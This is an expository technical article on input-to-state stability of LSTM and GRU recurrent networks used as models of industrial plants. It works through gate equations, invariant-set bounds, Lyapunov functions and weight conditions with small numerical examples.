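# Input-to-State Stability of LSTMs and Other Recurrent Networks, and What Bounded Outputs Imply for Safety

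## Writing an LSTM as a state-space system

Input-to-state stability (ISS) is a property from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering physical processes such as reactors, boilers and motors. In a system with this property, the internal state stays within a limit set by the size of the inputs, and the influence of the starting point fades. Control theorists developed the idea from about 1990 and later applied it to recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry some numbers over from each step to the next. The first proofs for these networks covered simpler designs. Since 2019, control theorists have also been proving ISS for the long short-term memory network (LSTM), an architecture from 1997.

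Engineers train LSTMs and other recurrent networks to imitate an industrial process, then build a controller on the network's predictions. If those predictions can grow without limit, or depend forever on a wrong guess about the starting state, engineers can guarantee little about the controller. Stability proofs rule out these failures, and researchers often present them as a step towards safety, though it is less clear how big a step they are. For example, if a model's predicted water level never passes ten metres, its output is bounded, but that bound doesn't rule out an overflow in a tank three metres tall.

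All of these proofs begin by rewriting the network in the form that control theorists use for almost everything else, the state-space system.

### State, input and output

Take a water tank with a pump that fills it and a drain at the bottom, and look at it once a minute. Let x be the water level in centimetres and u the centimetres that the pump adds in a minute. Suppose the drain removes a tenth of the standing water each minute (a real drain is less tidy), and a sensor gives y, a tenth of a volt per centimetre. Then

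x⁺ = 0.9x + u

y = 0.1x

where x⁺ means the value of x one step later. With an empty tank and u = 1, the level goes 1, 1.9, 2.71 and creeps up towards 10.

Here u is the input, y the output and x the state. The state is whatever one has to know about the past in order to predict the future. Knowing that the pump adds 1 cm this minute does not settle the next level, which will be 1 cm if the tank is empty and 10 cm if the water already stands at 10. Because time moves in whole steps, the system is a discrete-time one, and its general form is

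x⁺ = F(x, u)

y = G(x)

with x, u and y now lists of numbers (vectors) and F and G any functions at all. Tanks are also a real test case in this field. De Carli, Previtali and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos-Free Networks Are Stable Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks to predict the level of a lower tank in a four-tank system from the flows of two pumps, with a sample every 15 seconds.

### Why engineers train a recurrent network as a model

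In control engineering, the plant is the physical process to be controlled. Engineers traditionally derive F and G from physics. Bonassi (2023), in *Reconciling Deep Learning and Control Theory*, lists the drawbacks: the derivation takes time and close knowledge of the system, some of the physical laws may be unknown, and a model built for one operating point often has to be redone when the plant moves to another. The alternative is system identification, in which engineers apply varied inputs to the plant, record the outputs, and fit a flexible model to the data without modeling the plant's internal physics.

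An ordinary feed-forward neural network is an awkward choice for modelling the tank, because it maps the same input to the same output whatever came before, while the tank's output also depends on its past. Some engineers get around this by giving the network past inputs and outputs as well. A recurrent network has internal loops, so it has a state. Bonassi cites results that recurrent networks can in principle approximate any dynamical system, and applications from chemical and pharmaceutical production to the heating of buildings. The oldest designs trained badly because the error signal sent back through the time steps during training tends to shrink to nothing or blow up. The usual remedy is the LSTM's gates, which are adjustable factors between 0 and 1.

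The drawback of this flexibility is that standard gated networks can oscillate without settling or behave chaotically, in ways that depend heavily on the initial state, as De Carli and colleagues point out. The tank above does neither. An engineer who knows that the plant settles would want the model to settle too, and would prefer a proof that it does to a few reassuring simulations.

### The LSTM, gate by gate

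A layer with n units has two vectors of n numbers each. The cell state c is the long-term memory. The hidden state h is a gated version of c, and it feeds both the output and the next step.

At every step the layer computes four intermediate vectors from the present u and the present h. Three of them are gates, which use the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) to turn any number into one between 0 and 1. The forget gate sets the fraction of the old c that stays:

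f = σ(W_f u + R_f h + b_f)

The input gate sets how much new material enters:

i = σ(W_i u + R_i h + b_i)

The output gate sets how much of c shows in h:

o = σ(W_o u + R_o h + b_o)

The new material itself, the candidate g, comes from the hyperbolic tangent, which returns numbers between −1 and 1:

g = tanh(W_g u + R_g h + b_g)

The matrices W weight the input, the matrices R weight the hidden state, and the vectors b are constant offsets called biases. Training sets all of them. With ∘ for multiplication entry by entry, the layer then updates its memory and produces its output:

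c⁺ = f ∘ c + i ∘ g

h⁺ = o ∘ tanh(c⁺)

y = Ch + b_y

In the equation for c⁺, f corresponds to the 0.9 in the tank and i ∘ g to the pump, except that both now vary with the input and with h. Even a small network has many adjustable numbers: a layer with seven units and one input has 252, not counting the output map. De Carli and colleagues took this layer size from earlier work on a pH reactor.

The equation for h⁺ contains c⁺, but the next state should depend only on present quantities. Substituting the expression for c⁺ gives h⁺ = o ∘ tanh(f ∘ c + i ∘ g), where everything on the right is a function of c, h and u. We can therefore stack c on top of h in a single vector x of 2n numbers and write the seven equations as x⁺ = F(x, u) and y = Ch + b_y. Bonassi, Terzi and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Neural Networks*, put the network in this form before analysing its stability, though they call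 c the hidden state and h the cell state, the reverse of common usage.

A nonzero candidate bias b_g pushes the state away from zero even without input. If u and b_g are both zero, a network that starts at c = h = 0 stays there, because the candidate is tanh(0) = 0 and the gates, whatever their biases, only multiply terms that are zero. Bonassi and colleagues therefore count b_g as a second, constant input, which they describe as a matter of consistency with the existing theory.

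These equations also involve a choice of timing. The output is computed from the present h, which was set in the previous step, so the present input affects the output only one step later. Control engineers call such a system strictly proper. The tank is strictly proper too, because turning up the pump changes the next sensor reading but not the current one. De Carli and colleagues instead compute the output from h⁺, as machine-learning software usually does, so the present input affects the present output. The state equation is the same in both versions, so a stability result about the state holds for both. The timing matters more once a controller computes u from y, because if y already depends on u, each depends on the other within the same step.

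### One unit, by hand

A single unit with a single input is small enough for pencil and paper. Set all gate weights and gate biases to zero, so that every gate equals σ(0) = 1/2 for good, and set b_g to zero as well. Writing w and r for the two weights left in the candidate gives

c⁺ = c/2 + (1/2) tanh(wu + rh)

h⁺ = (1/2) tanh(c⁺)

and y = h will do for the output. A gate that never moves is not much of a gate, so this is a rather degenerate LSTM, but it keeps the two-part state and the loop from h back into the candidate.

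Take w = r = 1, start from c = h = 0 and hold the input at u = 1. In the first step the candidate is tanh(1) = 0.762. Half of that goes into c, which becomes 0.381, and h becomes half of tanh(0.381), or 0.182. Two more rounds of the same arithmetic give:

| Step | h before | Candidate tanh(1 + h) | New c | New h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.762 | 0.381 | 0.182 |
| 2 | 0.182 | 0.828 | 0.604 | 0.270 |
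| 3 | 0.270 | 0.854 | 0.729 | 0.311 |

If the input stays on, the state levels off near c = 0.874 and h = 0.352. If the input drops to zero after the third step, c falls to 0.515 and keeps falling.

### Several layers, and the GRU

Deeper networks connect LSTM layers in a cascade, each with its own c, h and weights. Every layer after the first takes as input the updated hidden state h⁺ of the layer below. Bonassi uses h⁺ rather than h because with h each layer would add a step of delay, and an input to a ten-layer network would need ten steps to reach the output. The output map uses only the last layer's hidden state. The networks in *Infinity-norm-based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory networks* (2025) have the same structure, with LSTM layers followed by one "fully connected" layer, which is the machine-learning name for the map Ch + b_y.

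Stacking all the c and h vectors into one long state again puts the cascade in the form x⁺ = F(x, u). Each entry of h is a number between 0 and 1 times a number between −1 and 1, so it always lies between −1 and 1, and every layer receives an input of known maximum size. Bonassi and colleagues use this bound to reduce the question for the whole network to a separate check on each layer.

The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a later and lighter design, has no separate cell state. In Bonassi's version, with the letters used above,

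z = σ(W_z u + R_z h + b_z)

f = σ(W_f u + R_f h + b_f)

g = tanh(W_g u + R_g (f ∘ h) + b_g)

h⁺ = z ∘ h + (1 − z) ∘ g

and the output is again y = Ch + b_y. The forget gate f now acts on h on its way into the candidate. The update gate z makes the new h a weighted average of the old h and the candidate. So the state is h alone, n numbers where the LSTM has 2n, and training has three sets of gate and candidate weights to find where the LSTM has four.

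### Measuring size, slope and decay

Stability theorems compare the sizes of vectors, which are measured with norms. The Euclidean norm ‖v‖ is ordinary length, so the vector (3, −4) has norm 5. The infinity norm ‖v‖∞ is the largest absolute value of any entry, which is 4 for the same vector. The size of an input sequence is the largest norm it reaches over time. The choice of norm changes the numbers in a bound, but Bonassi proves that a system that is ISS in one of the usual norms is ISS in all of them. The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. In the infinity norm, this factor is the largest sum of absolute values in any row.

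A function has Lipschitz constant L if changing its argument by some amount changes its value by at most L times as much. The constant is 1/4 for the sigmoid and 1 for tanh, which are their steepest slopes, both at zero. If the input to a gate's sigmoid shifts by 0.4, the gate's value therefore shifts by at most 0.1. The factors of 1/4 that appear throughout LSTM theory come from the sigmoid's Lipschitz constant.

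All of this requires bounded inputs, which are usually rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. For example, a pump flow between 0 and 10 litres a minute becomes (flow − 5)/5. Terzi, Bonassi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Model Predictive Control with Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, allow a general maximum u_max and note that the limit may come from the equipment itself, since a valve can only open so far. Scaling based on data does not guarantee the bound. De Carli and colleagues compute their scaling from the training data alone, which is sensible when testing a model, but any later input beyond the range of those data falls outside [−1, 1], where the theorems no longer apply.

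Next come two kinds of function that appear in nearly every definition. A function of class K is continuous, starts at zero and strictly increases: 10s, say, or s². It belongs to class K∞ if it also grows without limit, which tanh(s) does not. A function of class KL has a second argument, time. It increases with the first argument and fades to zero as time goes on, like 3s · 0.9^k at step k. The tank has both. If it starts at level x₀, its level after k minutes is at most

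0.9^k · |x₀| + 10 · (largest |u| so far)

where the first term is of class KL in |x₀| and k, and the second of class K∞ in the size of the input. The 10 is the sum 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … of everything that the drain has not yet removed. A bound with this pattern is what ISS requires.

In the tank, the state decays because 0.9 is less than 1. When the state is a vector, a matrix A replaces the 0.9, and the corresponding condition is that A is Schur stable, meaning that all its eigenvalues have absolute value below 1. Singh and Raman (2025), in *Echo State Networks as State-Space Models*, recall the standard result that the state of a linear system x⁺ = Ax decays exponentially to zero from every start exactly when A is Schur stable. The state can still grow before it decays. Suppose A has rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5). Both eigenvalues are 0.5, yet the start (0, 1) goes to (2, 0.5), then (2, 0.25),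 then (1.5, 0.125), and eventually decays to zero. The infinity norm of A is 2.5. A matrix norm below 1 guarantees Schur stability, but this example shows that it is not necessary, so tests based on norms can reject stable systems.

### From input-free networks to networks with inputs

According to Bonassi, most early stability results for recurrent networks concerned simple networks in continuous time and left out the input. The first work on LSTMs also left it out. In *Some Local Stability Properties of an Autonomous Long Short-Term Memory Neural Network* (2018), Stipanović and colleagues linearised an LSTM without inputs around the state zero and found that local stability depends on only one of the weight matrices. The one-unit example makes this plausible. Close to zero, the gates multiply tiny numbers, so small changes in the gates have little effect, and the update reduces to c⁺ ≈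 c/2 + (r/2)h and h⁺ ≈ c/4 + (r/4)h. The eigenvalues of this system are 0 and 1/2 + r/4, so zero attracts nearby states when r lies between −6 and 2. This local result does not cover states further from zero or networks that receive inputs.

A global condition for the input-free LSTM appeared in 2019. At about the same time, Bonassi and colleagues described the earlier analyses as input-free and "only local", which slightly understated them, since Bonassi's later survey credits previous work with conditions under which single-layer LSTMs forget their initial state. A controller needs a plant model with an input, and Bonassi and colleagues gave a condition on the weights that guarantees ISS for every admissible input. Terzi and colleagues followed with another condition for ISS and one for incremental ISS, which concerns the distance between two runs of the same network. Bonassi extended both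 properties to deep LSTMs and to GRUs. *Enhancing AI System Resiliency* (2025) relaxes the ISS condition of Terzi and colleagues using a family of sets for the initial state, in which their condition is the first case. De Carli and colleagues have since turned to architectures that are stable whatever weights training produces.

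## Bounded states and input-to-state stability compared

The output of an LSTM stays bounded whatever weights training produces, because the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent are bounded functions. ISS is a stricter property that only some LSTMs have. Papers often name bounded outputs as a benefit of ISS, so it helps to establish how bounded an LSTM already is before checking its stability.

### Bounds that hold for any weights

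After a single step, every entry of h lies between −1 and 1, even if the network starts at h = 50 and receives enormous inputs. Since y = Ch + b_y, each output then differs from its bias by less than the sum of the absolute weights in its row of C. With weights 2, −0.5 and 1 and a bias of 0.3, for example, the output lies between −3.2 and 3.8. The same bound holds for the GRU if its h starts between −1 and 1, since averaging h with the candidate keeps it in that range.

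The cell state c is harder to limit, since it accumulates and no function squashes the total. Here we need bounded inputs. Terzi and colleagues compute a gate bound for each gate, the largest value it can take when inputs stay within u_max and the entries of h within 1. The sigmoid is an increasing function, so it is enough to bound its argument, which in each row is at most the sum of the absolute weights and the absolute bias, with the input weights multiplied by u_max. The forget gate bound f̄ is the sigmoid of the largest of these row sums. The same recipe gives ī for the input gate, ō for the output gate and, with tanh in place of the sigmoid, ḡ for the candidate. All four are below 1, and every entry of c satisfies

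|c⁺| ≤ f̄ |c| + ī ḡ

Now set c̄ = ī ḡ / (1 − f̄). If |c| ≤ c̄, the right-hand side is at most f̄ c̄ + (1 − f̄) c̄ = c̄. The states whose c entries all have magnitude at most c̄ therefore form an invariant set. A cell state that starts outside this set also stays bounded, because its excess over c̄ shrinks to at most f̄ times its previous value at each step.

Terzi and colleagues trained a seven-unit network on a simulated chemical reactor in which a valve controls the acidity. They reported f̄ = 0.82, ī = 0.51 and ḡ = 0.93, so c̄ is 0.51 × 0.93 / 0.18, or about 2.6. The forget gate has the most influence on this result. A network that can hold its memory for longer can also accumulate more of it, so with f̄ = 0.99 and the other two values unchanged, c̄ would be about 47.

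### Inputs without a limit

If the inputs are unbounded, f̄ and ī can be arbitrarily close to 1, and the only remaining bound is |c⁺| < |c| + 1, so the cell state can grow by up to 1 per step. Consider a unit whose forget and input gates both equal σ(u) and whose candidate is tanh(u). Under a constant input, c settles at e^u · tanh(u), which is about 2 for u = 1, about 20 for u = 3 and about 148 for u = 5. Each of these values is finite, but no single bound holds for every u. If u itself rises by 1 at every step, the gates approach 1 so quickly that c keeps growing by almost 1 per step indefinitely.

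Because h = o · tanh(c) stays below 1, each output stays within the corresponding row sum of C. An LSTM's output is therefore bounded even when its state is not.

### Shrinking the invariant set

The gate bounds above allow entries of h as large as 1, but inside the invariant set they cannot exceed ō · tanh(c̄), which for the reactor network is 0.61 × 0.99, or about 0.60. *Enhancing AI System Resiliency* uses this smaller bound to recompute the gate bounds. Let η be the current bound on the entries of h, starting at η = 1. Each round computes the gate and candidate bounds with the recurrent weights multiplied by η, then c̄ from those bounds, and then a new η = ō · tanh(c̄). Every function in this chain is increasing, so a smaller η leads to smaller gate bounds, a smaller c̄ and an even smaller η. The resulting sets are therefore nested. Each set is also invariant, because while h stays within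 the new η, it also stays within the old one, so the gate bounds computed from the old η still hold and neither c nor h can leave the set.

In the one-unit example with w = r = 1 and inputs up to 1, all gates are 1/2 and c̄ equals the candidate bound tanh(1 + η). The first rounds give:

| Round | η used | Bound on c | New η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.964 | 0.373 |
| 1 | 0.373 | 0.879 | 0.353 |
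| 2 | 0.353 | 0.875 | 0.352 |

The bounds converge to c = 0.874 and h = 0.352, the values at which the unit levels off when the input stays at 1. No smaller bound could be correct, since the state reaches these values. The bounds are rarely this tight for larger networks. They assume that every gate and candidate reaches its maximum at the same moment, which may never happen, so the final set can still be conservative.

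The limit of these rounds has no general formula. The paper approximates it from above using the convexity of the functions involved, but repeating the rounds also works. In the paper's tests on 20 randomly initialised networks, estimates of recovery time based on these sets stopped improving after about 20 rounds. The refinement requires the initial state to lie in the smaller set. LSTMs usually meet this requirement because engineers usually start them from zero, which is in all of the sets.

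The gain from the refinement depends on how strongly h acts on the gates. In the reactor network, the recurrent weight matrices of the three gates each had norm 0.01, so lowering η from 1 to 0.60 would barely change the gate bounds. Any substantial gain would have to come through the candidate.

The treatment of biases also affects the gate bounds. Terzi and colleagues add the absolute value of each gate bias, whereas *Enhancing AI System Resiliency* keeps its sign, so a negative bias lowers the bound. But the paper then replaces any negative total with zero, so no gate bound can fall below 1/2. The invariance argument works without that step. For a network whose forget gates never rise above 0.1, omitting it would lower the forget gate bound from 1/2 to 0.1.

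### The definition of input-to-state stability

A network can satisfy all of these bounds and still behave in ways that a control engineer would call unstable. ISS excludes much of this behaviour. In the form that Terzi and colleagues use for LSTMs, the network is ISS if there are a function β of class KL and two functions γ_u and γ_b of class K∞ such that

‖x(k)‖ ≤ β(‖x(0)‖, k) + γ_u(max ‖u‖) + γ_b(‖b_g‖)

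at every step k, for every initial state, every admissible input sequence and every value of the candidate bias b_g. The functions must be the same for all of these cases.

The term β(‖x(0)‖, k) limits the effect of the initial state. It may exceed ‖x(0)‖ at first, so the state can grow before it decays, but it must fall to zero as k increases. The term γ_u(max ‖u‖) limits the effect of the input. Because γ_u is continuous and zero at zero, small inputs can have only small lasting effects. The bias term works in the same way.

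The maximum runs over the whole input sequence, but one large input in the distant past does not loosen the bound permanently. The inequality holds for every initial state, including the state the network reaches after that input. If we take that state as the new initial state, the maximum covers only later inputs, and β describes how the effect of the large input fades. By the same reasoning, if the input fades to zero and b_g is zero, the state also fades to zero.

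The definition requires only that suitable functions exist. Sontag explains this choice in *Input to State Stability and Related Notions* by starting from the linear case, where the bound contains constants, as in the water tank. A nonlinear change of variables turns those constants into functions, and he wanted a notion of stability that still holds after such a change. As a result, the statement "this network is ISS" contains no numbers. The proof by Terzi and colleagues does give constants for networks that pass their weight test. In their bound, β takes the form μλ^k · ‖x(0)‖ with μ ≥ 1 and λ between 0 and 1, and the other two terms are constants times max ‖u‖ and ‖b_g‖.

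For the one-unit example with w = r = 1, such a bound takes only a few lines. Since |tanh(s)| ≤ |s|, we have

|c⁺| ≤ |c|/2 + |h|/2 + |u|/2 and |h⁺| ≤ |c⁺|/2

After the first step |h| is at most |c|/2, so |c⁺| ≤ (3/4)|c| + |u|/2. Adding up the contributions over time gives, in the infinity norm,

‖x(k)‖∞ ≤ (4/3) · 0.75^k · ‖x(0)‖∞ + 2 · max |u|

The unit is ISS. An input that never exceeds 0.01 can hold the state at a size of at most 0.02, wherever it started.

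### Lyapunov functions

Bounding the whole trajectory directly, as above, gets unwieldy for more complicated systems. The usual tool is a Lyapunov function V(x), a single number that measures how far the state x is from zero, a bit like stored energy. It lets us bound the state at all future times by checking how V changes over one step.

An ISS-Lyapunov function for an LSTM is a continuous V with two properties. It lies between two functions of the state's size,

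ψ₁(‖x‖) ≤ V(x) ≤ ψ₂(‖x‖)

and in one step it changes by

V(x⁺) − V(x) ≤ −ψ(‖x‖) + σ_u(‖u‖) + σ_b(‖b_g‖)

where ψ₁, ψ₂ and ψ are of class K∞ and σ_u and σ_b of class K (σ without an index remains the sigmoid). The first property makes V small exactly when the state is small. According to the second, V must fall whenever the state is large compared with the inputs. For the tank, V = |x| will do, since |0.9x + u| − |x| ≤ −0.1|x| + |u|. It falls whenever the level exceeds ten times the input, which is the factor of 10 in the tank's bound.

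Bonassi and colleagues use the sum of the absolute values of all entries of c and h. In the one-unit example with w = r = 1, that is V = |c| + |h|, and the inequalities from before give

V(x⁺) − V(x) ≤ −V(x)/4 + (3/4)|u|

so V falls whenever it exceeds 3|u|.

Jiang and Wang (2001), in *Input-to-state stability for discrete-time nonlinear systems*, supplied the discrete-time theory behind this method. A discrete-time system is ISS if and only if it has an ISS-Lyapunov function, and the same is true of the continuous-time systems that Sontag treats. Failing to find such a function does not prove that a system is not ISS, because V might have a form that nobody has tried.

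Engineers can check a deep LSTM layer by layer because a chain of ISS systems is itself ISS, as Sontag shows using Lyapunov functions. For two systems, the method is to choose a function for each so that the lower system's decay term is larger than the disturbance it causes in the upper one, and then add the functions.

### The candidate bias as a second input

When u, b_g and x(0) are all zero, the right-hand side of the ISS inequality is zero, so the network must stay at zero, as an LSTM without a candidate bias does. But with b_g = 0.5, w = r = 1 and no input, the one-unit example settles at c = 0.657 and h = 0.288. If the definition counted only u as an input, this network would not be ISS, because its state would have to approach γ(0) = 0. That would not indicate a fault in the network, since the bias only moves the resting point away from zero, exactly as a constant input of 0.5 would.

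Counting b_g as a second input solves the problem formally. The state then has to end up within γ_b(‖b_g‖) of zero. In the one-unit example, the earlier calculation gives a radius of 2 × 0.5 = 1, which exceeds 0.657.

This solution makes ISS a property of a family of networks that differ only in the candidate bias b_g. The guarantee that the state decays to zero at zero input applies only to the network with b_g = 0, and training almost always produces a nonzero b_g. When b_g is nonzero, ISS guarantees only that the state ends up in a ball around zero at zero input. It doesn't guarantee that the state converges to an equilibrium, or that there is only one equilibrium.

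### A network that is bounded but not ISS

Let us keep the gates of the one-unit example at 1/2, set b_g = 0 again, and raise the recurrent weight r from 1 to 4. With zero input, a resting point has to satisfy c = tanh(4h) and h = (1/2) tanh(c), or in one equation

c = tanh(2 tanh(c))

Zero is a solution, and so are c ≈ ±0.89, with h ≈ ±0.36 respectively. The resting point at zero is unstable because the larger eigenvalue there is 1/2 + 4/4 = 1.5, which exceeds 1. From c = 0.1 and h = 0, the cell state first drops to 0.05, then rises to 0.24 after five steps and 0.75 after ten, and converges to about 0.89.

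This network satisfies every bound from the start of this section. Its h stays below 1/2 after the first step, and its c never leaves the interval from −1 to 1 once inside. But it isn't ISS, because the ISS inequality would require the state to decay to zero when the input and bias are zero, and a state that starts at c = 0.89 and h = 0.36 stays there. It has no ISS-Lyapunov function either, because the function would have to decrease at a point where the state does not move.

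Comparing the refined bound on c for different input limits makes the difference visible. In this example the bound is also the value that c approaches when the input is held at the limit, with w = 1 throughout and, in the bottom right entry, a small positive start:

| Input limit | Bound on c for r = 1 | Bound on c for r = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.874 | 0.987 |
| 0.1 | 0.193 | 0.913 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.893 |
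| 0 | 0 | 0.890 |

Both columns are bounded. For r = 1, the bound goes to zero as the input does, as it must if γ_u is of class K∞. For r = 4, it falls only to 0.89. Sontag defines an asymptotic gain as a function that is zero at zero and limits the eventual size of the state in terms of the input. He reports that a continuous-time system is ISS if and only if it has an asymptotic gain and is stable at zero input. The unit with r = 4 meets neither condition.

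Such a network may still be useful. Starting from zero, a single input of 1 followed by zero input sends it to the upper resting point, and a single −1 sends it to the lower one, so the unit stores the sign of the pulse indefinitely. Overwriting the memory takes a longer signal. From the upper resting point, three steps at −1 bring c down to 0.07, and if the input then stops, c climbs back up. After a fourth step at −1, it goes to the lower resting point instead. An ISS network cannot have this kind of one-bit memory. A bit that never fades would be an error in a model of a heated tank or a reactor that always settles, but it might be what a model of a machine with a latch or a relay needs.

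### What ISS adds when the state is bounded anyway

Dashkovskiy (2025), in *Introduction to input-to-state stability*, considers a system whose state decays to zero without input and asks whether, once the input is switched on, the state exists at all times, is bounded, is small if the input is small, and fades if the input fades. All four properties hold for linear systems. They can fail for nonlinear systems, but ISS guarantees them.

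For an LSTM with bounded inputs, the first two answers are always yes, and the other two follow from decay at zero input. On a bounded invariant set, an LSTM is ISS exactly when its state decays to zero with the input and the candidate bias both at zero. "Decays" here means that a single class-KL function bounds all the trajectories. It isn't enough for each trajectory to reach zero eventually, since some might first move far from zero, even from starting points very close to it.

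Let v be the input and the candidate bias together, and let F(x, v) be the state that follows x. Let X be an invariant set that is compact, meaning that it is bounded and contains its boundary. One example is the set of states with |c| ≤ ī/(1 − f̄) and |h| ≤ 1 in every entry, which works for every candidate bias because its bound uses 1 in place of ḡ. Let v range over a compact set that contains zero.

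If the network is ISS, setting v = 0 leaves only the term β, so the state decays. For the other direction, suppose that the state decays when v = 0. The standard converse theorem for systems without inputs then supplies a continuous Lyapunov function V on X with

V(F(x, 0)) − V(x) ≤ −α(‖x‖)

for some α of class K∞. With the input switched on, the change in V splits into two parts:

V(F(x, v)) − V(x) = [V(F(x, 0)) − V(x)] + [V(F(x, v)) − V(F(x, 0))]

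The first bracket is at most −α(‖x‖). In the second bracket, V and F are continuous, so they are uniformly continuous on compact sets. A small v therefore changes V(F(x, v)) by only a small amount, with one bound that holds for every x in X. The largest possible change, ω(‖v‖), shrinks to zero with ‖v‖ and lies below some class K function. Therefore V satisfies the ISS-Lyapunov inequality on X, and the network is ISS there.

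The starting region can be arbitrarily large. For any M above ī/(1 − f̄), the set with |c| ≤ M and |h| ≤ 1 is also compact and invariant, so the same argument applies, though the functions β and γ may be different.

Compactness is essential here. Sontag gives the example of a system whose state is pulled back towards zero with a force of arctan(x), which never exceeds 1.57 however large x becomes. In discrete time, we can write it as

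x⁺ = x − arctan(x) + u

With u = 0, the state decays to zero from any initial value. With u held at 2, it grows by at least 0.43 at every step, so the system cannot be ISS. The argument doesn't apply here because the system has no compact invariant set for such inputs. The sigmoid and tanh in an LSTM prevent this kind of failure.

Systems like this one still have a weaker property called integral ISS, whose bound uses the input accumulated over time instead of the largest input. *Qualitative equivalences of ISS and lp-gain stability properties for discrete-time nonlinear systems*, by Tran, Kellett and Dower, builds on the known result that, in discrete time, integral ISS is equivalent to decay at zero input. An input held at 2 accumulates without limit, so integral ISS allows the state to grow endlessly. An LSTM with integral ISS also has full ISS because of its compact invariant set.

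ISS on a compact region is itself a recognised notion. In *Computation of Local ISS Lyapunov Functions for Discrete-time Systems Via Linear Programming*, Li and Grüne cover the region, except for a small neighbourhood of zero, with small simplices, the higher-dimensional relatives of triangles. They then compute a V that is linear on each simplex, and their program also minimises the gain. This method could give actual numbers, which the compactness argument does not provide. But even the seven-unit reactor network has a 14-dimensional state, and the number of simplices in a reasonably fine covering grows exponentially with the dimension.

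Bonassi and colleagues slightly overstate what ISS implies when they write that it makes the effect of the initial state on the output vanish over time. This is true when the inputs fade and the candidate bias is zero, but it can fail under a persistent input. In a version of the one-unit example with r = 1.5 and b_g = 0, the input controls only the input gate, i = σ(5u). Without input the gate is 1/2 again, and after the first step |c| shrinks by a factor of at least 0.875 each time, so by the compactness argument the network is ISS for bounded inputs. If the input is held at 1, the gate opens to 0.993, and two resting points appear at c ≈ ±1.05. The sign of the initial state determines which one the network reaches, so the effect of the initial state never vanishes. ISS allows this because both points lie within γ_u(1) of zero. Ruling it out requires incremental ISS, which compares two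 runs directly.

### Whether ISS is needed for bounded outputs

Bonassi and colleagues state that ISS entails a bounded set of reachable outputs, and they use this to justify their safety verification method, which estimates that set from random simulations. The implication is correct, because ISS bounds the state and the linear map Ch + b_y then bounds the output. But an LSTM's outputs are bounded even without ISS. They also note, before their stability analysis, that every entry of h lies between −1 and 1, which already bounds Ch + b_y. The one-bit memory with r = 4 has bounded outputs as well. An LSTM therefore needs no stability condition if the only purpose is to keep its reachable outputs finite.

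Bonassi and colleagues warn that a bound computed from the ISS inequality may be too conservative. The constants of the reactor network allow a rough comparison with the invariant set. With these constants, the input and bias terms in the formula of Terzi and colleagues add up to about 11 × (‖W_g‖ · max ‖u‖ + ‖b_g‖). The invariant set alone keeps the Euclidean norm of the whole state below about 7.2, so the ISS bound is smaller only if the expression in brackets is below about two thirds. At full-size inputs, the ISS bound probably offers little or no improvement, since the published bounds imply that ‖W_g‖ + ‖b_g‖ is at least about 0.6.

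The ISS bound is more useful for small inputs because its input term shrinks as the inputs do, while an invariant set computed once for u_max stays the same size. But the bias term remains, so a trained network with a large b_g has a large bound even at zero input. Engineers who want the tightest limit on the output for a given input range would do better to recompute the refined invariant set for that range. Whether that limit is safe for the plant depends on where the safe set lies.

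## Weight conditions that guarantee input-to-state stability of an LSTM

An engineer can show that a trained LSTM is ISS by finding a Lyapunov function for it, but this is hard when the state has dozens of entries. Control theorists have used Lyapunov functions to derive inequalities on the weights that guarantee ISS for any LSTM that satisfies them. The tests by Bonassi and colleagues and by Terzi and colleagues require computing only a few matrix norms. Both tests are sufficient but not necessary, so a network that fails them may still be ISS.

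### One step of the network, in norms

The two proofs start from the same estimate of a single step. In c⁺ = f ∘ c + i ∘ g, the forget gate multiplies each entry of c by at most the gate bound f̄, so f ∘ c is at most f̄ times as large as c. Likewise, i ∘ g is at most ī times as large as g. Because |tanh(s)| ≤ |s|, the candidate g is no larger than its argument W_g u + R_g h + b_g. Together these facts give

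‖c⁺‖ ≤ f̄ ‖c‖ + ī (‖R_g‖ ‖h‖ + ‖W_g‖ ‖u‖ + ‖b_g‖)

and since h⁺ = o ∘ tanh(c⁺),

‖h⁺‖ ≤ ō ‖c⁺‖

Both inequalities hold in the Euclidean norm, the infinity norm and the 1-norm |v|₁, which is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. The 1-norm of a matrix is its largest column sum of absolute values. The inequalities depend on the weights of the three gates only through f̄, ī and ō, and are otherwise linear in the norms of c, h, u and b_g.

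### The Lyapunov test

Bonassi and colleagues choose V = |c|₁ + |h|₁. After one step, V is at most (1 + ō)|c⁺|₁. Inserting the estimate for c⁺ and subtracting the old V gives

V(x⁺) − V(x) ≤ [(1 + ō) f̄ − 1] |c|₁ + [(1 + ō) ī |R_g|₁ − 1] |h|₁ + (1 + ō) ī (|W_g|₁ |u|₁ + |b_g|₁)

If both square brackets are negative, V falls whenever the state is large compared with the input and the bias. The test therefore consists of two inequalities:

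(1 + ō) f̄ < 1 and (1 + ō) ī |R_g|₁ < 1

Let δ > 0 be such that both brackets are at most −δ. Then the first two terms add up to at most −δV, and the factor (1 + ō) ī in the last term is below 2. These bounds give the ISS-Lyapunov inequality, so the network is ISS.

### The matrix test

Terzi and colleagues keep the sizes of c and h apart instead of adding them. They work in the Euclidean norm. With d = ‖W_g‖ ‖u‖ + ‖b_g‖ for everything that comes from outside, the two estimates become

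‖c⁺‖ ≤ f̄ ‖c‖ + ī ‖R_g‖ ‖h‖ + ī d

‖h⁺‖ ≤ ō f̄ ‖c‖ + ō ī ‖R_g‖ ‖h‖ + ō ī d

The coefficients of ‖c‖ and ‖h‖ form a 2×2 matrix A with rows (f̄, ī‖R_g‖) and (ō f̄, ō ī‖R_g‖). By their theorem, the network is ISS if A is Schur stable.

A system of two numbers, p and q, can establish the stability of the LSTM's 2n-dimensional state. Let p and q start at ‖c(0)‖ and ‖h(0)‖ and follow the same two relations with equality signs. No entry of A is negative, so increasing p or q never makes either of them smaller at the next step. Therefore, if ‖c‖ ≤ p and ‖h‖ ≤ q at one step, both bounds also hold at the next, and since they hold at the start, they hold at every step. When A is Schur stable, the influence of the starting values on p and q fades exponentially, and what remains is proportional to the largest d. The norms of c and h are at most p and q, so the network's state obeys the same kind of bound.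 The network may still be stable when A is not Schur stable, because p and q can grow while the network's state decays.

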